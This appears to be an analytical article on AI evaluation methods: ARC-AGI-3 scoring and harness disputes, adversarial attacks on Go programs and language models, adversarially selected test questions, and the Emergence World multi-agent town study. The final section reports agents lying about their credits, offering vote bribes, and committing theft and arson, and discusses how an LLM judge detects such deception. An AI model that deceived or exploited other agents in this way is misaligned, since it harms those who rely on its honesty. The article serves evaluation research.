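ARC Prize's launch slogan was that humans score 100%, meaning that each game was finished by at least two people, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 of which (42%) finished the game. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

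ARC Prize's documents conflict on which games are harder. The technical paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper's description. The conflict matters because ARC Prize uses the gap between scores on the two sets to look for leaks and overfitting.

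### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores a model by how few actions it needs. At launch, the score for a completed level was

min(1, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the model needed. If the person took 20 actions and the model took 40, the model scored 25%. Thinking time and tool calls don't count as actions.

Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a model matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns 0.25, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

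In April 2026, ARC Prize changed two parts of the method. The human figure had come from the second-best player on each level. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky player could set a standard that others couldn't reach by reasoning. ARC Prize now uses the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it.

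The second change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, although the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. For example, a model might easily beat the human figure on levels 1 to 4 but score 64% on level 5 by taking 25 actions where the human figure is 20. It would get 88% for the game under the old limit and 98% under the new one, because its strong levels now partly make up for the weak one. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for people as well as AI.

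Recalculated scores can depend on which formula is used. The technical paper squares the 1.15 limit, which would allow a level score of 132%, whereas ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 115%. In the last example, the paper's formula would give the model 100%.

### Objections to the scoring

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes slow play. A model that finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as humans scores 25%, the same as one that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and can't do anything in the rest. Without squaring, the slow model would score 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous. But the two models have very different abilities, and an evaluator can distinguish them only by also reporting the number of completed levels.

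The objection matters less for strong systems, which tend to play efficiently once they understand a game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human figure on 66% of them. It scored 59.4% and probably lost most of the other points on levels it never finished.

The human figures are also noisy. Only two people finished bp35, so the standard for its last level is the number of actions the slower one took. If that person had needed 30% more actions, a model's score on the level would be 69% higher, up to the limit, because 1.3² = 1.69. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its standard.

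To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It argues that this hardly affects scores, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level 3 also can't play the later levels, which carry the most weight.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, every leading model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best official score at the end of June was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

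Astra's results differ because of the harness. In the "Standard" harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
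| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's November newsletter, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had given Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79%. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so chance could explain a difference of two points.

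GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,098, and its score of 99.9% cost $18,817. The cheaper run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning, however, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The human testers had about 20 minutes for each game and no scratch pad, whereas the score doesn't account for how long a model thinks before it moves.

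A model's notes matter a great deal in the Standard harness. Astra developed its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models' notes.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI had challenged the official results before Astra appeared. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from only its past moves and short notes.

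The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a picture of the grid takes 4,096, and the history can hold at most 42 pictures. A person needs about 50 actions to complete level 6 of the game vc33, so the harness could delete the beginning of a level before a model reached the end.

Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as much text. They argue that evaluators should use these settings because OpenAI trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

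ARC Prize had two reasons for using a minimal harness. The first was to test every model under the same conditions, which is why official scores avoid settings specific to one company, according to a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder. The second was that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

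The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses made for particular games, but not against the settings OpenAI used. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can switch the setting on. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, later made a similar distinction. According to Noqta, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings available to all customers if evaluators report them along with the cost.

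The argument about fair comparison is stronger, but the same harness can handicap models to different degrees. A model that does most of its reasoning in private loses nearly all of it between moves, while a model that writes all its reasoning in its reply loses little. Astra's results may show this effect. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at low reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra may have worked through the problem in its reply, which it could reread on the next move. ARC Prize published only one run at each setting, so this explanation needs testing. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

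Google's chess harness also discards reasoning between moves, but a model playing chess can recover most of what it needs from the board. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules the model has worked out are not on the grid, so losing them does much more damage. An evaluator testing whether models can learn during a game should let them keep what they have learned. The Standard harness is still useful for testing how well a model chooses what to write down.

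ARC Prize has published results from both harnesses since September, which is better than choosing one because the choice can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness, but Fable has no Provider Adapter score, so it is unknown which model would do better when each has its own memory features.

### Harnesses made for the benchmark

Other groups have built much more elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program's predictions against past moves, and plan its next moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 98.98%.

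In both cases, when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure a first encounter with a game, and people got only one attempt. The games were also public. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

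The annual competition controls for this by using hidden games and cutting off internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won in December 2026 with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model running for nine hours on one graphics processor. The entry's agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Developers built these systems for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a model in the Standard harness.

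### What each score supports

| Set-up | Example | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | How well a model learns a new game when it must write down whatever it wants to remember |
| Provider Adapter, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | How well a model learns a new game with memory features that its customers can use |
| Custom harness, public games | Zeng and colleagues with Claude, 98.98% | What models and a specialised harness can do together on games the builders could study |
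| Competition entry, hidden games | Tufa Labs, 72.56% | What a specialised system can do offline on limited hardware |

All four are evidence of skill at short puzzle games with fixed rules. The Standard score is best for comparing models under one interface, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone deciding what to build with a model.

Mixing the columns produces false comparisons. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did the same. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That sentence doesn't mention the harness or that 99.9% was the best result from six reasoning settings.

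A report of an ARC-AGI-3 result should therefore include:

- the set of games and the version of the scoring rules;
- what the model keeps between moves and which tools it has;
- the reasoning setting, and the results of any other settings the evaluator tried;
- the number of runs, and whether any second attempt replaced a first;
- the number of levels completed, the limit on actions and the cost.

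### A gap that closed within months

At the launch in March, ARC Prize presented the low scores as evidence of a gap between people and AI, saying that models could carry out instructions but couldn't yet explore an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it. It also expected models to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but this prediction had failed by September.

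Part of the gap came from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score with no change to the model, so the low early scores reflected lost memory as well as weak exploration. Better models also contributed, since the best Standard score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The scoring made progress look more sudden than it was. A model that needs four times as many actions as a person scores 6% on a level, and halving its actions twice raises that to 100%.

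Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The technical paper suggests this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmarks' colour code correctly without being told it. There is no such evidence about Astra. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how it works, and without details of its training they can't rule out that it was trained on similar games. Marcus finds the result impressive but doubts that it will carry over to open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

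A low score on a new format shows that current models fail in the harness the evaluator chose, but not how long they will keep failing. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap". Before describing a low score on that test as a gap between people and AI, ARC Prize could run the same models with their memory features switched on and report how an average person scores by the same formula.

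## Searching for the opponent or question that exposes a weakness

A league rating measures a player's average performance against the opponents that entered. An evaluator can also search for an opponent that beats a particular player, which tests that player against the worst case the search can find. A player with a high rating can still do badly on this second test.

Suppose the leader of a 20-player league wins 80% of its games against each of the other 19, who are equally strong. Then a specialist joins, which beats the leader every time but wins only 10% of its games against anyone else. The leader's average falls to 76%, still far above the other players' average of about 50%, and the specialist comes last with 14.5%. A Bradley–Terry fit to these results would predict that the leader beats the specialist 94% of the time, although the leader has lost every game between them.

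Even without a specialist, which player ranks first can depend on how the evaluator counts wins. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game in which a single card can eliminate a player, covers 1.33 million games. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents, because some agents beat weak opponents by wide margins while others narrowly beat nearly everyone.

In large games, nobody can compute the best response to a player exactly. Researchers instead train a program to beat that player and measure how much it wins. As *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes about the bluffing game Liar's Poker, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter may exist. This method can still reveal differences that ordinary matches miss. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each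 other differed by 28 points against exploiters trained to beat them. The researchers trained only one exploiter per agent, so chance in training may explain part of that gap.

### How weak programs beat KataGo

The best-known case is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that lost to human amateurs but reliably beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

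KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves so that it would not just imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running KataGo on chosen positions but not seeing its weights. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo. As its results improved, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead.

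The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training against the patched KataGo took about 14% of KataGo's own training compute and produced a different adversary. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

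More search only partly protected KataGo from the adversary. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When it examined 10 million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72%. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

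The adversary's losses to amateurs show that it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being a stronger Go player overall. An evaluator who trains an exploiter should therefore also test it against other opponents.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Pelrine also used the trick to beat another program, Leela Zero, which the adversary, without retraining, beat in only 6% of games. The weakness therefore concerns a general type of position rather than one memorised sequence of moves.

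### Testing the defences with new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. A later version of KataGo won all 50 games in one test against the old adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against that same version, with KataGo using more search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which may judge groups of stones too locally, with a vision transformer. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

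| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
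| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The other attackers all used rings again, with differences a person would find minor.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions a move. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But each defended program had learned to stop particular attacks and still had the underlying weakness. Replaying the original attack is therefore a poor test of a repair, and an evaluator should train a new attacker against the repaired system.

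### Exploiting a language model

Language models can have the same kind of weakness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a negotiation game. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, whose rewards fell. GPT-OSS-120B was using its low reasoning setting, so it might resist better with more reasoning. When the small model was instead trained against agents that cooperate only with partners who do the same, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

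An evaluator can't rely on a fixed opponent to find an AI system's weaknesses, since even a near-perfect poker program may not adapt to the player it faces. People sometimes find these weaknesses without any training runs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that human players beat trained fighting agents fairly consistently by defending and timing their low kicks.

Training an exploiter can take thousands of games, which is expensive against a leading model. Finding a question the model answers wrongly costs much less because each attempt needs only one reply.

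### Questions written to defeat a model

Adversarial NLI (2020) and the Dynabench platform (2021) made this approach popular. In Adversarial NLI, people tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong when judging whether one statement follows from another. They did this in three rounds, according to *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Bowman explains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that writers in such projects can see the model's answers in real time and usually have an incentive to make it fail.

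Models can also write the questions. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is based on a 1535 contest in which the mathematicians Tartaglia and Fior each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all the problems he was given, and Fior solved none. In *MathDuels*, 19 models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit that treats each problem as an opponent.

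The models had difficulty writing hard problems. After a verifier model removed 11 faulty problems, 39% of the rest were answered correctly by every solver. Asking the strongest authors to plan a problem and then make it harder raised the solvers' error rate from 5% to 25%. Xu and colleagues report that 27.6% of the problems by the two newest models were too hard for at least one of the three previous leaders, compared with 8.0% of those by the other models. They count 275 problems by the two newest models, which wrote only 60 in the main experiment, so this comparison must include additional problems.

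*The Token Games* requires each model to solve the puzzles it writes. Each puzzle is a short program, and any input that makes it return "true" is a solution, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge. In 918 duels, models failed to score with 84% of the puzzles they wrote, either because the opponent solved them (56%) or because the writer's own solution was wrong (28%). When the researchers gave the puzzles to three other models, the models that had written the hardest puzzles for their opponents ranked almost the same (rank correlation 0.99), so the difficulty was not just due to one opponent's quirks.

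A third design rewrites existing questions. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise standard programming problems until a panel of four models failed or ten rounds had passed. Across twelve other models, average accuracy on problems with known fast algorithms fell from 86% to 56%. The rewriting thus made the problems harder for models outside the panel too, although some were closely related to those on the panel.

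### Why the target model's score is misleading

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. An evaluator tries 1,000 questions on A and keeps the 200 that A gets wrong. On those 200, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. If the evaluator had kept B's failures instead, B would score 0% and A 80%. The models are equally good, so the ranking depends only on which model's failures the evaluator kept.

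Bowman concludes that absolute scores on tests made from a model's mistakes are meaningless as measures of ability. The target model will score zero however few mistakes it makes, and closely related models will also do badly because they tend to make similar mistakes. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that Adversarial NLI was harder for every model tested, but there were signs that it was disproportionately hard for the model it targeted.

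Selecting questions with a panel of target models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator keeps a question if fewer than half of four models answer it correctly. Model A's answer affects the selection only when exactly one of the other three is right. The evaluator then keeps the question if A is wrong and drops it if A is right, so A's vote can only add questions that A failed. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a panel member can never gain from its own vote if the evaluator scores the same answers used to select the questions. In Li's tests on a programming benchmark, the penalty persisted when the same models answered in another prompt format. Filling half the panel with one family of models also slightly disadvantaged models from that family that were not on the panel.

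### Faulty questions among the failures

Selecting the questions a model fails also selects faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 2% of the candidate questions have a wrong key, and the target model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. Out of 1,000 candidates, the evaluator keeps 98 real failures and 20 faulty questions, so 17% of the test is faulty. This share grows as models improve. If the model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, about half of the test is faulty.

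Checks of published tests support this concern. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions designed to be hard for leading models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely from this set had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 27 items on which every generative model in its panel disagreed with the answer key, and found that some were mislabelled.

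### A recent design that retests its questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) searched for simple questions that leading models still get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question, which produced 315 families of questions.

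Four people tried the original question in each family, and the researchers dropped the 64 families where fewer than three people solved it. After an audit, they removed another 115 of the remaining 251 for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. That left 136 families of four questions each.

The researchers then asked each of 18 newer models every question six times. None of these models had been used to select the questions. The top five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. A test made from questions that earlier models got wrong can therefore be easy for later models, and the way the questions were selected doesn't show how often later models fail.

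Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8%. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt would do this only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ = 0.61), so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions.

Selection had the opposite effect on human scores. People correctly answered 80.3% of the original questions and 90.8% of those left after filtering. The rise comes partly from removing faulty questions and partly from keeping only questions that at least three of the four people had solved.

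### Reducing the bias

Retrying failed questions helps an evaluator distinguish lasting weaknesses from unlucky answers. Suppose A always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions and has an 8/9 chance of answering each of the others correctly. It would again score 80% overall, and half of its 200 failures would be due to chance. On a second attempt at those 200, it would score about 44%, compared with 80% if all its failures were due to chance and 0% if they were all lasting.

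For a fair ranking, the evaluator should choose target models from several developers and score models that took no part in the selection. Filtering a test against one model also may not be effective against a better one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions filtered until one model could no longer guess the answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6 could still recover about half of the answers that way.

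The evaluator also needs to publish how many questions the search tried. A model that failed 20 of 100 questions and a model that failed 20 of 100,000 would yield tests of the same size, even though the first failed far more often.

### What a search can prove

One defeat that others can repeat proves that a weakness exists, no matter how many ordinary games the player has won. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before them.

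A failed search for a weakness proves much less than a successful one, because the searcher may have been too weak. During the nine rounds of training, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust to the attackers trained against them. The last attacker in the series beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

A search for failures can't measure how often a weakness matters in use. An evaluator needs a random sample of real tasks to estimate that, and even this estimate assumes that users won't start looking for the weakness. After the ring trick became public, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. A rare failure may be acceptable in a system that summarises meeting notes, but it is a serious risk in one that negotiates with strangers, because they can repeat whatever works.

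## Running a virtual world: the Emergence World study

Unlike the tests described so far, which give a model something to win or solve, a virtual world puts a group of agents in a shared place and lets them decide most of what they do. In Smallville (2023), researchers at Stanford put language-model agents with memories into a small town for up to seven simulated days and observed believable social behaviour. Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, ran for about four hours in Minecraft with up to about 1,000 agents, who took on different jobs, collected taxes and spread a religion. Emergence World, by the company Emergence AI, ran for 15 days and compared five towns that were meant to differ only in the language model behind the agents.

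### The town and its rules

Each town has ten agents and over 40 locations, including homes, a library, a town hall and a police station. Its time and weather match New York's, and the agents can read live news and search the internet. They act only through a set of more than 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Four of the tools let an agent punch, threaten or rob another agent, or set a building on fire.

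An agent's memory consists of an automatic record of events and conversations, a diary the agent keeps, and a record of its relationships, such as whom it trusts.

Each agent loses energy constantly and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. An agent that runs short can also ask the others for credits or steal from them.

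Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of all agents support it. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. Successful proposals can amend the constitution, add a tool or remove an agent, and a separate language model carries them out.

Akkil and colleagues write that the rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the prompts they publish are less clear. The prompts list punching among the ways to gain "Influence", one of an agent's four needs, and then describe physical violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool labels arson a crime but allows the tool's use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Neither these prompts nor the original constitution bans deception, and elsewhere the paper treats it as breaking no explicit rule.

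Some of the roles also encourage conflict. Anchor, the "Conflict Mediator", is told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found from the logs that complaints had no effect. Influence had no effect either, although the prompt presented it as a need. The study therefore tests how agents behave when their prompts suggest crime as an option and nobody punishes it.

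### What happened in the five towns

Four of the five towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four models. The crime totals below come from the company's website, where Akkil and colleagues also describe the study.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
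| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, roughly 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | None | 0 |

The crime total for the mixed town is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, not 352. Threats may account for some of the difference, because the paper defines crimes as punches, thefts and fires, while an earlier project page also includes intimidation. However, the breakdown itself includes at least one threat. The paper also attributes 28 fires to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. Citations of these numbers are therefore clearer if they specify which count they use.

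Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted almost four times as long, so both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. Grok's true rate is higher if some of its agents died before the fourth day.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that agents in Grok's town appeared to die from lack of energy, so crime probably wasn't the direct cause. Thefts and fires could still have contributed, since an agent needs credits and access to its home to recharge. The agents in GPT-5-mini's town committed hardly any crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. Their low crime total is weak evidence of good behaviour, because they did very little of anything.

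Claude's town had a 98% approval rate, and Akkil and colleagues describe any rate above 85% as a "rubber stamp", meaning that proposals pass with little opposition. But a proposal passes automatically once six other agents support it, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each, so voting may often have ended before the last three agents could object. The 32 new articles included a tax on inaction and a requirement that public claims be testable, but the number of articles doesn't show whether agents obeyed them.

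### Indicators that disagree

Akkil and colleagues describe each town with eleven indicators instead of a single score, and the towns rank differently on each. The mixed town lost seven agents but came first for exploration. At least three agents visited each building, and 82% of the ordinary tools were used by at least three agents. The town also had the most public writing and the most active economy. Gemini's agents declared the most relationships, 43 out of a possible 90, and committed 683 crimes. Several indicators count events from the whole run, so deaths near the end hardly affect them.

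Claude's town had no crimes but the most verified deception. The researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent said it had no credits, usually while asking another agent for one, although the records showed that it had some. They did not count 11 other suspicious messages, which were part of two experiments in which agents agreed to spread false claims to see how the others would react. An evaluator should decide before the run whether the definition of deception includes declared experiments, because including them raises the total for Claude's town from 18 to 29.

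The 18 false claims do not show that Claude's agents were more inclined to lie than Grok's. A claim sent to five agents counts five times, and all 29 messages came from about six episodes. Claude's town also lasted much longer, so its 18 cases come to 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day for the four verified cases in Grok's town.

An earlier list by Akkil and colleagues had only nine indicators and did not include deception. Under that list, Claude's town would have had a perfect safety record.

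### Checking an LLM judge against the records

Counting punches is easy because each one is a separate tool call, but a lie looks like any other message. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. They gave all 70,489 logged actions to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50.
2. The judge decided whether each action was a violation and, if so, whether it involved violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding.
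3. The researchers compared every deception flag with the software's records of credits, votes, proposals and actions.
4. They counted a case as deception only if the records confirmed that the claim was false.

| Town | Deception flags | Confirmed | Wrong | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
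| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers kept only 12 of the judge's 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of the 16 in Gemini's town. More than half of the flags they dropped were for claims they could not check, so the judge may have been right about those. If all nine such claims in the mixed town were lies, its total would be 21, more than the 18 in Claude's town. The researchers may also have been too cautious. One of their examples of an uncheckable claim is "I rewrote the ledger", but no tool allowed an agent to do that, so the claim must have been false.

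The judge's accuracy varied between towns. Excluding uncheckable claims and declared experiments, 63% of its flags were correct in the mixed and Gemini towns, half in Grok's and all in Claude's. An evaluator therefore can't use a judge's error rate in one town to correct the results in another.

Many of the judge's errors involved true accusations. In Gemini's town, an agent correctly complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, but the judge flagged the complaint as fabricated. It also wrongly flagged offers to buy votes as lies. Its counts of ordinary crimes were unreliable too. In GPT-5-mini's town, it flagged 23 violations of all kinds, compared with two recorded crimes. Such counts were inflated partly because the judge included failed attempts and agents' notes about earlier crimes.

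The records can show that a statement was false but not that the speaker knew it. In the mixed town, two seconds after a transfer failed, an agent called Genome said that it had sent the credit. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but Genome may have missed the error message. The false claims of poverty are stronger evidence of deception, because every agent's prompt shows its current balance. In Grok's town, for example, an agent with about 15 credits kept telling others that it was dying and needed a credit.

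The audit could also miss lies, since the researchers checked only the messages that the judge had flagged. The judge saw at most 300 characters of each action's details, and it skipped up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns because of technical failures. It caught every punch, theft and fire, but its instructions named the tools for those actions, so this is weak evidence of how well it catches lies.

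Checking a small random sample of unflagged actions could miss many lies. If a sample of 200 contained none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 lies in a town with 20,000 actions. Comparing every message about an agent's credits with the records, whether or not the judge had flagged it, would be more effective.

Records also help distinguish offers from completed deals. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Only one of the vote deals went through, and it was an exchange of votes without any credits. No bribe succeeded in any town. Because a deal can fail when the other side refuses or breaks its promise, the number of offers is better evidence of whether Grok's agents were willing to buy votes than the number of completed deals.

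### Do agents change with their neighbours?

The study's most important safety claim is that a model's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", and their main evidence is a comparison of violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
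| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Each figure behind the large fall in Grok's violation rate comes from one reported run. The 2,277 actions Grok's agents took in the mixed town are not independent, because one punch can start a long series of reprisals. Whether a quarrel begins on the first day can therefore change the rate for the entire run. In Grok's own town, Blackbox and Anchor exchanged punches within hours of the start, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations.

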